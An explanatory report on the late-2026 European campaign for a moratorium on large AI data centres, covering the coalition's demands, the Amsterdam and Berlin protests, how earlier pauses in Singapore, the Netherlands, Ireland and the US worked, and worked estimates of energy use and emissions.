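# The call for a moratorium on large AI data centres in Europe

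## The coalition, its demand and the protests of November 2026

On 6 and 7 November 2026 campaigners across Europe protested against the building of large data centres, the sites that house the computers behind online services and artificial intelligence (AI). Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of more than 100 groups, had called for the protests and demanded "an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe". A moratorium is a pause that an authority imposes on an activity for a set time or until certain conditions are met; "freeze" and "pause" mean the same thing in this debate. By contrast, the European Commission, the EU's executive, set the aim in April 2025 of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, as Turki noted in *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* (2026), a preview of the protests on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

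The events ranged from a small rally in Berlin to the occupation of a Microsoft building site in Amsterdam, where police arrested more than 200 people.

### What a data centre is and how big it can get

A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. It has its own power supply and cooling. The coalition calls data centres "warehouses for computers" in its launch statement, which Jones (2026) reproduced for the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland in *Communities and campaign groups plan Europe-wide action to stop “dirty” data centres*.

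The industry usually measures a data centre's size by its IT load rather than its floor space. IT load is the power that the computing equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The Microsoft site in Amsterdam is a 78 MW campus, according to *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026). If that is its IT load, and the machines drew all of it all year, they would use about 683 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The site would use more, because cooling needs power too. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the electricity a site uses divided by what its computers use. At a PUE of 1.3, the Amsterdam site would use roughly 890 gigawatt-hours a year. Servers seldom run at full power, so the real figure should be lower.

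Some projects are far bigger. Jones mentions an application for 1 GW at Chapelcross in Scotland. For comparison, all the data centres in the EU together have around 9 GW of IT load, according to an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF, which Turki cites in *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (2026).

"Hyperscale" means very large. Such sites usually serve Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, but the threshold varies by source. The Netherlands has had a national ban on hyperscale data centres since 2022, but critics of the Amsterdam campus say, according to Gore-Langton, that it gets round the ban because on paper it is three smaller data centres. An "AI data centre" is one whose main job is to train or run AI models. It needs more power per square metre than an older data centre, but the label has no fixed legal meaning. Reuters reported in *UK activists plan protests over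 climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026) that Britain has no formal definition even of a plain data centre. The coalition's texts refer to "large", "hyperscale" and "AI" data centres without distinguishing between them, and they give no threshold in megawatts, so a government that wanted to grant the demand would first have to choose one.

### The demand and the nine grounds for it

The coalition writes on its website that the explosion of AI data centres is "taking a toll that we can no longer afford". It calls on elected local, national and European leaders to adopt moratoria on construction until "we, the people, have democratically decided what is needed" for AI and data centres to serve people and the planet.

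That sentence leaves some doubt about when the pause would end and what it would stop. In its launch statement of 2 October, the coalition wanted the pause to last until the environmental, democratic and social impacts had been "properly scrutinised", which an inquiry could do in a year or two. A democratic decision about what AI is for has no obvious end date. *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush* (Turki, 2026) describes a pause on new large-scale projects, but the website text calls for a pause on construction, which, read literally, includes half-finished buildings like the one in Amsterdam.

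The Stop Dirty Data Centres slogan varies by language. The English word "dirty" suggests that a clean data centre would be acceptable. Campaigners in Spain marched under the Spanish version, *Basta de centros de datos* ("enough data centres"), which has no such adjective, and neither does the Catalan version. However, the description on the Spanish page limits the target to polluting and hyperscale sites.

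Four of the coalition's nine grounds for acting concern the buildings and the equipment inside. The coalition argues that neighbours lose green space, clean air and drinking water and have to live with noise. It says data centres also push up energy bills and take the grid connections that new homes need. It objects that they run increasingly on fossil fuels and use the most fresh water for cooling when the weather is hottest. It also says their chips, which operators replace every few years, cause mining, pollution and electronic waste.

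The coalition gives three more grounds that concern AI and other digital services, wherever the servers are. It says that chatbots and addictive platforms harm young people's mental health, that surveillance is growing, and that computing power is being used in war. It also says that data centres employ few people and that the AI services they house destroy jobs elsewhere. Finally, it accuses big technology companies of lobbying governments to fast-track construction, operating in secrecy and bypassing the protections that communities would otherwise have.

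A pause on construction would directly address most of the complaints about buildings, at least for sites that do not exist yet. It would address the complaints about AI only indirectly, because a chatbot or the software for a military contract can run on servers in another country. According to Turki, opponents of AI still target data centres because the industry is largely intangible and data centres are the part of it that people can find.

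### Where the coalition came from

Jahangir (2026), in *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash*, interviewed three of the organisers and then two journalists for a podcast that the online publication Tech Policy Press released on the first day of the protests. The organisers were Owen Espley of the British environmental charity Global Action Plan, who coordinates the coalition; Aurora Gómez of the Spanish group Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud dries my river"); and Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland. The journalists were Mei-Ling McNamara of Investigate Europe, who had reported on labour abuses at data centre building sites, and Daniel Howden, whose organisation, Lighthouse Reports, has brought a legal challenge over EU secrecy about the environmental impact of data centres. The challenge was brought under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental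 information.

Jahangir contrasted the protests with the Commission's European AI Innovation Month, a programme held that same November to showcase AI as a source of competitiveness. She presented the conflict as one about control: who decides on Europe's digital infrastructure, who bears the cost and who keeps the companies in check. None of the five guests speaks for the Commission or a data centre company, so listeners hear the case for expansion secondhand.

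The coalition's name comes from Britain, where Global Action Plan coordinated two days of protest under the banner "Stop Dirty Data Centres" on 27 and 28 February 2026. According to Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026), campaigners rallied outside the energy ministry in London and held a flash mob in Iver, Buckinghamshire. Residents protested at Brick Lane in east London, where they wanted social housing on the site of an old brewery, and at North Ockenden on the city's eastern edge, where they feared that 30 days would be too short to digest more than 2,700 pages of documents about a 600 MW project. Hundreds of people also marched to the offices of AI companies and called for citizens' assemblies on AI. The campaign thus combined planning disputes with objections to the technology from the start. Twelve organisations backed the protests, several of them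 residents' associations or local branches of Friends of the Earth.

The charity also runs a petition, and its wording is a good deal more exact than that of the European demand. In Global Action Plan's *Tell the Government to stop dirty data centres*, signatories ask British ministers to halt the construction of new AI data centres until the government has a framework that settles four matters:

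- how many data centres the country needs, what for and where;
- how other parts of the economy will keep their access to clean power and water;
- what total of emissions and other environmental harm is acceptable, and how developers will mitigate it;
- how the industry will report its power and water use openly.

A government could meet those conditions and then let building resume. The petition's case is based on the length of the grid connection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to draw power from the electricity network. Reuters reported in February that about 140 proposed British data centres could require 50 GW, more than the country's peak demand of 45 GW on 11 February. The queue reflects how much power developers have requested, and Global Action Plan itself notes that the government expects demand to be 44 GW lower.

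The work began earlier in Spain. Gómez told Jahangir that her group had spent four years travelling to very small places that faced data centres, or the mines and energy projects that go with them. Rural communities were talking about land and water while people in the cities were talking about AI, and she credits the group with bringing the two conversations together. In Ireland, data centres already take 23% of the country's electricity. Leonard said Irish campaigners had called for a moratorium in several earlier waves, but in the past year and a half a run of new proposals had coincided with high electricity bills, and the people living near the sites had become much better organised.

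The European coalition went public on 2 October with 42 groups in ten countries. Twelve days later, Climática's *David suma fuerzas frente a Goliat* (2026) put it at more than 40 groups in eight countries. By the end of the month, *Aragón se planta contra los megacentros de datos* (González Izagirre, 2026) reported more than 80 organisations, and within another week the total passed 100. Niamh Fitzgibbon of Data Centre Awareness Kildare, an Irish local group, explained the coalition's appeal in the launch statement: "Too often each community fights this alone". AlgorithmWatch's *How to Resist Data Centers*, a guide for European residents, similarly recommends contacting groups in neighbouring regions and finding hydrologists, energy analysts and planners who can test a company's claims.

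The supporters listed on the coalition's website include the Irish heritage body An Taisce, the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, a citizens' initiative against a data centre in the Austrian town of Kronstorf, an anarcho-syndicalist confederation from Alcalá de Henares, the IT workers' section of a Spanish trade union, and Ban Data Centres in Epping Forest.

Participants agree on a pause but much less on what should follow it. Turki found that some organisers oppose building any more data centres. Max Schulze, who directs the Dutch digital-rights group Leitmotiv, said that German data centres use only 35% of their capacity and Dutch ones about 30%, and asked, "So why build more?" Writing for another participant, the Balanced Economy Project, Godfrey (2026) says in *Stop Dirty Data Centres* that the point of a moratorium is "not to reject digital infrastructure". She wants time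 to ask who owns it, who funds it and who benefits. In March, Espley looked back on the British protests and similarly wrote of building only "the data centres we really need". Leigh Tugwood of the Iver Heath Residents Association told Reuters that his group supports a moratorium on hyperscale sites until there has been an informed debate and a public inquiry, and residents have a way to help design the process.

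This difference matters to a politician weighing the demand. Strict conditions might satisfy Global Action Plan or the residents of Iver Heath, but Schulze would still object to the next data centre.

### The two days in November

The largest confrontation was on the Friday in the west of Amsterdam, where Pure DC is building a €1 billion campus that Microsoft will rent in full. Several hundred activists scaled the fences despite a police presence and sprayed slogans on the unfinished walls, according to the AFP report in eNCA's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). Some climbed onto the roof and the cranes, and work stopped for the day.

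Geef Tegengas, a Dutch climate and justice group, organised the action. The environmental group Fossielvrij also took part. AFP reported that its members entered the site, while Hart van Nederland's *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft* (2026) places about fifty of them outside the fence. Extinction Rebellion and pro-Palestinian activists joined too. Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud and computing software to the Israeli military. Protesters chanted about Palestine as riot police pushed the crowd back with their shields.

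Nathan Timmer, the spokesman for Geef Tegengas, gave AFP reasons of both kinds. He cited electricity and water, and said that the centre would "facilitate AI warfare". He claimed that the site would use as much electricity as all the households in Amsterdam combined. Gore-Langton, citing the Dutch newspaper NRC, says it would use as much as the whole of Amsterdam. Homes account for only part of a city's demand, so the two comparisons cannot both be right, and Timmer's is the lower.

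The police arrested 218 people, up from early reports of 150 to 200. Nieuws.nl reported in *Alle 218 demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026) that all had been released by Saturday afternoon, one after a night in a cell. The police say that demonstrators forced their way in, damaged the site and took items that probably came from it. The police had also stopped one group on its way there with tools for getting in. The data centre is filing a criminal complaint for trespass, vandalism and burglary. Microsoft told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that it understood the strong emotions around the project and respected peaceful protest, but did not condone "actions that violate the law or endanger people's safety".

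Sources disagree on whether the occupation was part of the campaign. Gonzales (2026), in *Más de 100 grupos protestaron en 15 países de Europa*, attributes it to a group outside the campaign. Turki counts it as one of the campaign's actions, and AFP reported that the activists were responding to the call for two days of protest. Netzpolitik.org also credits its photograph of the occupied roof to the coalition. This suggests that a separate group ran the occupation and the coalition was willing to show it, although on its website the coalition refers only to exercising democratic rights to speak out, assemble and protest.

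In Berlin, where the protest was quieter, a small group stood outside two data centre campuses in the Mariendorf district on Friday afternoon with a banner reading "Data centers? No thank you!" The organisers called it the city's first protest against data centres and AI. The sites belong to NTT Data and Virtus, colocation providers that rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Once complete, the two campuses will have more than 100 MW of IT capacity. The protesters' spokesperson, Caro Weber of the group Interventionistische Linke, told Turki that they had chosen the afternoon of an open day, which the operator then cancelled for security reasons. Weber objected that nobody outside knows what the machines are for, whether deepfakes, disinformation or automated weapons. A passer-by said they had not known there was a data centre there.

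More than 130 people met in Berlin on Saturday at a conference where groups that oppose data centres compared experiences. Some of the groups use blockades and sabotage, and others work through local council meetings. Not everyone there wanted a halt. Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society told Turki that Europe needs to build data centres so that it doesn't depend on others for computing, but that it should first work out what it wants to use AI for.

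Activists also demonstrated in London and Vienna on the Friday. Spain had the densest programme. Del Castillo (2026), in *España lidera la primera movilización europea contra los centros de datos*, counted about 20 Spanish events among the 75 planned for the continent, and Martínez and Carballar (2026), in *Acciones contra los centros de datos en toda España*, published a guide to actions from Aragon to Andalusia. More than ten groups in the northern region of Aragon backed an event in Huesca on the Friday evening and a demonstration in Zaragoza the next day. In *Aurora Gómez*, an interview by Llorente (2026), Gómez says that technology journalists abroad now quickly associate Aragon with resistance to data centres.

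The Balanced Economy Project used the date to urge councillors in Oxfordshire to reject a £900 million development on protected land. Scottish campaigners scheduled their Edinburgh march for a week later, 14 November.

### How many groups, countries and actions

The published counts do not match.

| Date (November 2026) | Source | Groups | Countries | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Del Castillo | – | – | 75 planned |
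| 5 | Espley, speaking to Jahangir | 103 | 16 | 85 planned |
| 6 | Jahangir, introduction | more than 100 | 15 | – |
| 6 | Turki | around 100 | 15 | – |
| 7 | Gonzales | more than 100 | 15 | – |
| 10 | Turki | more than 100 | – | "a dozen" held |

The coalition was adding members by the day, so the difference between 15 and 16 countries is trivial, but the difference between 85 actions and a dozen is significant. Espley was counting planned actions on the eve of the protests, and he has an interest in a high number. Turki's dozen is the closest to a count made afterwards, but it refers to actions "held in European cities". About 20 events were planned in Spain alone, so if the dozen covered every action, most of the planned events did not take place. It more probably covers the street protests in larger cities, while the organisers' total also includes the talks, book launches and cycle rides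 promised in the launch statement. Tu Nube Seca Mi Río put a map of all the Spanish actions online on 11 November, but that settles the number for Spain at most.

Turnout is even harder to judge. The firm figures are several hundred people in Amsterdam and a little over 130 at the Berlin conference, and Turki called the Mariendorf rally small. By comparison, American opponents of data centres held around 140 protests in 42 states in July 2026. By November, the European campaign had shown that it could recruit organisations quickly, growing from 42 to more than 100 in five weeks, but there was much less evidence that it could draw large crowds to protests.

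## What a moratorium is, and what earlier ones did

To meet the coalition's demand, a government would have to turn it into a legal measure, and people use the word "moratorium" for quite different measures. Strictly, a moratorium is temporary and applies to a whole class of projects.

A moratorium differs from a ban in that it is meant to end. It becomes a ban in practice if it ends only on a condition that nobody can meet, and it can also lead to a formal ban. Groton, a town in Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet (about 460 square metres) and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to *Moratoriums*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, an American research group that favours such pauses.

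A refusal concerns one project, while a moratorium stops projects however good their applications are. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, set up a committee in 2024 to vet data centre applications. By late that year it had rejected about 30% of them for failing to show sustainable use of water and energy, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025). The rest went ahead, and the approval rate rose as applicants learned what the committee wanted.

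Waiting in the grid connection queue is not a moratorium either, because the developer keeps the right to build. But if the grid operator stops granting new connections, as happened around Dublin, the effect is much the same as a moratorium.

Approval with conditions lets a developer build if it can meet the terms. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five Australian researchers about a moratorium. Ehsan Noroozinejad favoured this approach, with a strict public-interest test for each project and no pause. Bronwyn Cumbo wanted a pause to give governments time to work out policies and planning procedures.

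### The five design choices

A moratorium has to specify how big a data centre must be to be covered, which stage of a project must stop, which authority stops it, how long the pause lasts and what ends it. The coalition's text specifies only the stage, which is construction, and leaves the other four open or vague.

**Size.** Groton measured floor area. In 2022 the Dutch government set a combined threshold of 10 hectares of land and 70 MW of electrical power. Amsterdam's policy starts at 5 megavolt-amperes (MVA), according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). Grid companies size connections in MVA, and for a data centre the figure is close to the number of megawatts. A European moratorium starting at 70 MW would be a very different policy from one starting at 5 MW. It might exempt both of the Berlin campuses where activists rallied in November, since they will have only a little over 100 MW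 between them.

An authority can impose a moratorium on applications, permits, grid connections or building work. If it stops applications, developers lose little, but projects already approved keep opening for years. Stopping building work has an immediate effect, which falls on companies that hold valid permits. Campaigners do not always distinguish between these stages. For example, *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026) first calls for a pause on construction and later says that Europeans deserve answers "before more large data centers are approved". Gómez and Leonard, two of the four people who wrote it, later spoke for the coalition.

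A moratorium can cover only what the body imposing it controls. A town council can withhold building permits and a grid operator can withhold connections, but neither can do both. A developer can avoid a town's moratorium by building in the next town. European law also sets limits. When the Dutch municipality of Haarlemmermeer restricted data centres, it checked whether its rules were necessary and proportionate under the EU's Services Directive (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2020).

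The AI Now Institute recommends that a moratorium last at least 180 days, so that residents have time to learn about the issue and take part. Coweta County in Georgia chose 180 days. Three Native American and environmental groups want a three-year moratorium on tribal lands.

**Exit.** Proposals vary most on this point. A pause can end with:

- a date, as in Prince George's County, Maryland, which passed a six-month moratorium in September 2025;
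- a law, as in the American bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, under which construction would stop until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation;
- a set of data, as Michael Vardon proposed on the Australian panel, where the pause would lift once the national statistics office had operators' energy, water and economic figures;
- answers from the authorities, as Thorne and colleagues propose;
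- a result, as in WeMove Europe's *Run EU data centres on 100% renewables!* (2026), a petition against any new data centres until they are compatible with Europe's climate goals.

The later conditions on the list are harder to verify than a date or whether a statistics office has the data. Thorne and colleagues want the Commission to show how much capacity Europe needs, who will benefit, how projects will avoid environmental harm and meet binding climate commitments, how they will add renewable power rather than compete for it, and how households will avoid higher costs. The Commission could publish a paper on all of this within a year, and the campaigners could still reject it. The coalition's own condition, a democratic decision, is even vaguer, because a referendum, a citizens' assembly or an ordinary parliamentary vote could each be said to satisfy it.

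### Hard cases

The coalition's wording would stop half-built sites that have all their permits, but earlier Dutch pauses spared such sites. The Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, responded to the halt in Amsterdam with *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019), stating that the halt had no impact on projects already under way. The later national restriction on hyperscale sites also spared those that existed or already had permission, according to *Challenges in the Dutch data center market*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If a moratorium followed those precedents, work on Microsoft's building site in Amsterdam would continue. A government that did stop it would probably face a claim for compensation.

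Thorne and colleagues want to pause *new* data centres, which arguably excludes extensions to existing campuses. Amsterdam's second freeze on data centre development, in 2023, explicitly included extensions. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal also covers updates to existing sites. But an operator can raise a site's power consumption without building anything, by replacing old servers with AI hardware. A traditional rack of servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while one designed for AI draws 60 or more, according to *AI and climate considerations* (2026), a policy paper by the think tank ISIS Malaysia. A pause on building permits would not cover such replacements, but a limit on grid connections would apply once the site needed more power than its contract allows.

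AI gigafactories are very large computing sites that the EU and its member states plan to support with public money. The coalition makes no exception for them. Thorne and colleagues seem to oppose one, since they write that copying the American model "with a European stamp" would harm communities. A government could still exempt gigafactories from a moratorium. Amsterdam's 2023 decision, for example, allowed data centres beyond its overall limit if they served a demonstrable interest of the city.

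Whether a pause applies to a hospital or bank that runs its own data centre depends on how the pause defines a data centre. Haarlemmermeer's zoning plan defines one as an enterprise whose primary purpose is to store and process information on servers, with no minimum size. This would cover a tiny commercial data centre but not a hospital's server hall of any size, because a hospital's primary purpose is to treat patients. DLA Piper points out that the definition fits the tenant who owns the servers better than the landlord who supplies power and cooling. A threshold in megawatts avoids these problems and would exclude most hospitals, but a large bank might need an exemption.

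The label "AI data centre" would cause more trouble than any of these. Since February 2026, Malaysia has restricted data centres that are *not* for AI, the reverse of what the coalition demands. ISIS Malaysia found that the government cannot enforce the restriction. Operators do not know what their tenants run and cannot guarantee it by contract, and the mix of workloads changes with demand. Officials can inspect only the hardware, such as the density of the racks and the type of cooling. If a European government paused only AI data centres, developers would have a strong incentive to describe theirs as ordinary cloud facilities, and inspectors would struggle to prove otherwise.

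Finally, a developer can split a project into units just under the threshold, which critics say happened at the Amsterdam campus. To prevent this, a moratorium can require officials to add together buildings that share a site, a tenant or a grid connection. It can also cap the total for a whole area, so that every unit counts towards the same limit and splitting gains the developer nothing.

### Singapore, 2019 to 2022

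Because approvals for data centres had accelerated, Singapore's government told the industry in 2019 that it would release no more state land for them and would pause their development on existing state land. Over five years it had approved 14 data centres with 768 MW of IT capacity on state-owned industrial land, compared with 12 and 307 MW in the previous five years. The Ministry of Trade and Industry gave these figures in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), to a member of parliament who had asked whether there was a moratorium. The ministry gave no end date for the pause but promised plans later that year.

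The review finished around the turn of 2022. In a second answer, *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), Singapore's Minister for Trade and Industry put existing capacity at about 1,000 MW and said that the country would be "more selective" from then on. Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022) reported that officials proposed to approve at most three projects in a pilot round, each of 10 to 30 MW and with a PUE of 1.3 or lower. The Economic Development Board (EDB) invited applications in July 2022.

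More than 20 proposals came in. A year later the board picked four and gave them about 80 MW in total, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). The winners were Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. A second round opened in December 2025 and again drew more than 20 proposals. Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026) reports that four firms received 50 MW each in August 2026, and that officials will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

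So demand did not fall. Companies queued up at each opening, but the state approved much less capacity than before. The two rounds total 280 MW in about four years, compared with an earlier average of roughly 150 MW a year. Capacity on the island still grew, reaching 1.4 GW by 2024, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. The 80 MW from the pilot round cannot account for the 400 MW increase, so most of it presumably came from projects approved before the pause.

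Stricter rules followed the pause. ISIS Malaysia notes that Singapore now requires a PUE of 1.25 or lower, at least half of the energy from green sources and the top tier of a national building certificate before it grants any capacity, whereas Malaysia mostly uses such standards to decide on tax breaks. It is less clear that the pause led to better technology. When another member of parliament asked which breakthroughs local companies had made during those three years, Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information replied in *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024) with a list of government consultations, the selective application round, a standard for running data centres safely at higher temperatures, and a roadmap. The reply named no breakthrough from the pause itself.

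### Did the building move to Johor?

A state committee counted 10 MW of data centre capacity in Johor at the start of 2021 and about 1.3 GW by November 2024, according to *Data Centres, Energy Demand and Sustainability*, a Fulcrum article by Sara Loo of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. The 1.3 GW includes planned as well as finished buildings, so the apparent 130-fold increase overstates what was built. The property firm Knight Frank, which Loo also cites, found 397 MW in operation in 2024 and 899 MW in the pipeline, which add up to about 1.3 GW. The Star's *Johor anchoring regional data centre boom* (2025) gives 5.8 GW for 2025, including 2 GW of new announcements.

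Researchers in the region agree that the pause helped Johor. In Fulcrum's *Data Centres*, Francis Hutchinson, also of ISEAS, calls it "the catalyst" for the boom. He adds that Johor had cheaper land, power and water, good fibre links to Singapore, and a government used to running industrial parks, while tensions between the US and China led companies to look for neutral locations. ISIS Malaysia says the pause redirected demand for hyperscale sites northwards. By contrast, *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) traces the growth to AI-driven events abroad and a series of improvised Malaysian measures that locked in big investors.

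A rough calculation helps to reconcile them. If Singapore had kept approving about 150 MW a year for three more years, it would have added around 460 MW, close to what Johor had running in 2024. Displacement could therefore explain most of Johor's early growth, but hardly the gigawatts that developers have planned since. Worldwide demand for AI is a more likely explanation for those.

Demand also continued to flow to Johor after the moratorium ended. In August 2026 the credit-rating agency Fitch expected much of the demand left unmet by Singapore's latest round to go there, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). This suggests that a lasting limit moves building elsewhere as surely as a temporary stop does. Singapore's planners seem content with that, as the EDB praised the winners of its first round for linking their sites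 with data centres offshore.

The move probably did not help the climate. ISIS Malaysia cites a forecast that Malaysia's grid will depend on fossil fuels for more than 75% of its power until at least 2033. Cumbo, who favours a moratorium in Australia, concedes that Singapore's moratorium ended up "exporting the problem to less regulated markets". New data centres in Johor must now wait until mid-2027 for a water connection.

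### Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, 2019 to 2020

Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, had little say over data centres before 2019. In many places the zoning already allowed them, and the grid companies had a legal duty to connect them, as the Dutch IT magazine Computable explained. The aldermen responsible thought data centres took up too much space and energy.

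Dutch councils can hold new applications while they write a zoning plan by adopting a *voorbereidingsbesluit*, or preparatory decision. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer (2020) described it as meant for markets that move faster than a council can make policy. On 11 July 2019 the Haarlemmermeer council used one to put data centres "on hold" throughout the municipality for one year. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), the official notice, says that the same applied to Amsterdam.

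Amsterdam's aldermen expected new rules by the end of 2019, but writing them took longer. When the council voted in December 2020, the city had issued no permits for major data centres for 18 months (Computer Weekly, *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*). Councillors chose the lowest of the growth options, a maximum of 67 MW a year (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Vestigingsbeleid datacenters 2020 2030 Amsterdam Duurzaam Digitaal eerste herziening*, 2026). The city directed new sites to designated areas and kept its centre closed to them for another five years. Haarlemmermeer first considered a ceiling of 750 MVA up to 2030 (DCD, *Amsterdam resumes data center building after year's moratorium*) and settled on 550 MVA (law firm Stibbe, *Increasing control of data centre locations*). The draft rules also included a PUE of 1.2, which is stricter than anything Singapore has required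 since.

Some of the demand went elsewhere. The local operator Switch Datacenters complained that foreign investors had read the headlines and ruled out the whole region, although the two municipalities made up less than 20% of it. Its managing director told DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* that if Americans "see headlines saying 'Amsterdam is closed,'" they just move on to another city. He has a commercial interest, but the market research firm DC Byte describes a similar pattern. Its *Amsterdam* reports that building picked up again after 2020 at a slower rate than before, with other markets offering strong alternatives. It also mentions the overloaded power grid, which would have slowed building even without a moratorium.

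Whether the rules improved depends on the municipality. Haarlemmermeer wrote its policy into a zoning plan, which binds developers. Amsterdam's first pause gave the city 18 months and produced a policy, but the city did not write it into a zoning plan and had no legal means to hold developers to it. In 2023 it had to put data centres on hold for another year to give legal force to a stricter policy of "no, unless". Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) set a limit of 350 MVA for existing initiatives.

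### Zeewolde and the Dutch halt of 2022

The national pause in the Netherlands grew out of a dispute over one project. In February 2021 Meta proposed a 200 MW data centre on 166 hectares of farmland outside Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000 people. Officials had negotiated with the company for two years without revealing its name. *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) tells the story from the campaigners' side. Eubanks runs a fund for groups opposing data centres.

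The council approved the project in December 2021. Within months, the government halted new hyperscale developments, a party opposed to the data centre won control of the council, and the Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta abandoned the project in July 2022.

The Dutch government (2022) explained in a ministerial letter that the halt would last nine months, to allow time to draft a permanent rule, and that municipalities would have to put building applications on hold. It applied only to sites of more than 10 hectares and 70 MW under the control of a single company. On a literal reading, a site had to exceed both thresholds, so the halt would not have covered an AI data centre with a large power supply on a small plot. Nor would it have covered a colocation campus with several tenants, whatever its size.

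Rogers and colleagues count Zeewolde among the movement's clearest victories. The campaigners did win, but the moratorium may have had little to do with it, because Meta could not have built its planned campus without the state's land, even if there had been no halt. The halt mattered more for later policy, since the government went on to restrict hyperscale sites over 70 MW to two designated locations. Of the earlier pauses, it had the tightest deadline and led to the most drastic permanent rule, perhaps because it concerned so few projects. Rogers and colleagues do not say where Meta put the 200 MW instead.

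### Dublin, 2021 to 2025

Irish campaigners had a moratorium bill in parliament, but it was the grid operator that stopped issuing new data centre connections around Dublin in 2021, because it feared blackouts. New connection rules replaced the halt in December 2025.

Data centres' share of Irish electricity kept growing during those four years. It rose from 5% to 23% in the decade to 2025, and forecasters expect 31% by 2034, according to Rogers and colleagues. A likely reason is that data centres connected before 2021 kept adding servers. An operator with a contract for 50 MW may draw only a fraction of it in its first years, and a stop on new connections doesn't prevent it from drawing the rest later.

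Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth are suing to overturn the new rules, so these groups, at least, do not regard them as an improvement. Rogers and colleagues blame the way the pause began, because nobody had voted for it and there was "no political win to defend" when the engineers lifted it. A democratic mandate might have produced tougher terms, although Amsterdam's council had one and still needed a second attempt.

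### What American experience shows

Turki writes that grassroots opposition in the United States has already proved moratoria effective, because local groups have blocked or delayed projects worth more than $300 billion since the start of 2025. That figure comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, and covers projects held up by local opposition of every kind. A council may have refused a permit, residents may have sued, or a developer may have withdrawn, all without a moratorium. The total also includes delayed projects, which may still go ahead, and a project that moves to the next county still counts as a success for its opponents in the first.

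In a 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Politicians have responded to this opposition, and by July Seattle had become the largest American city with a moratorium. New York's State Assembly had also passed a bill that could create the first statewide one. An environmental campaigner in North Carolina counted 20 local moratoria in her state.

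At the national level, Sanders announced his bill with Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026 and introduced it in the Senate. In June, more than 520 organisations asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of hyperscale data centres nationwide, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Most of the local pauses are too recent to show whether demand fell or better rules followed.

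The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoria at every level of government, warns that a local one can push development into a neighbouring area with weaker protections. It says some developers already move in this way when they meet local opposition, and cites a project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affects the same air and water.

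## The claim that the energy, climate and water costs are too high

The coalition first argues that the planned data centres would use so much electricity and water, and cause so many emissions, that Europe should pause their construction. The European Commission acknowledges that the impact is "substantial" and attributes it mainly to cooling water and, where the electricity is not yet decarbonised, to CO2. The dispute is over how large the impact will be and how much of it a European pause would prevent.

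The coalition does not give a standard for judging what is "too high". The most obvious one is the EU's goal of cutting emissions by 90% from their 1990 level by 2040, which would leave the whole Union a little under 500 million tonnes a year. If data centres emitted 5 million tonnes of that, the effect would be small, but at 100 million tonnes other industries would have to cut their emissions further to compensate.

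### A 100 MW site, worked through

A data centre with 100 MW of IT load would be somewhat larger than the Microsoft campus in Amsterdam. At a PUE of 1.3, it would draw 130 MW with every server running at full power. At 70% average use, it would draw 91 MW on average and consume about 0.8 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is 1,000 gigawatt-hours) a year. The resulting CO2 emissions depend on the power stations that supply it.

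| Electricity supply | CO2 per kWh | CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with mostly hydro, nuclear and wind power | 30 g | 24,000 tonnes |
| Grid near the European average | 200 g | 159,000 tonnes |
| Gas only | 400 g | 319,000 tonnes |

The source of the electricity changes the result by a factor of 13. At 35% average use, Max Schulze's figure for German data centres, the emissions would halve. A more efficient building, with a PUE of 1.2, would lower every figure in the table by only 8%. The figures exclude the manufacture of the chips and the construction of the building.

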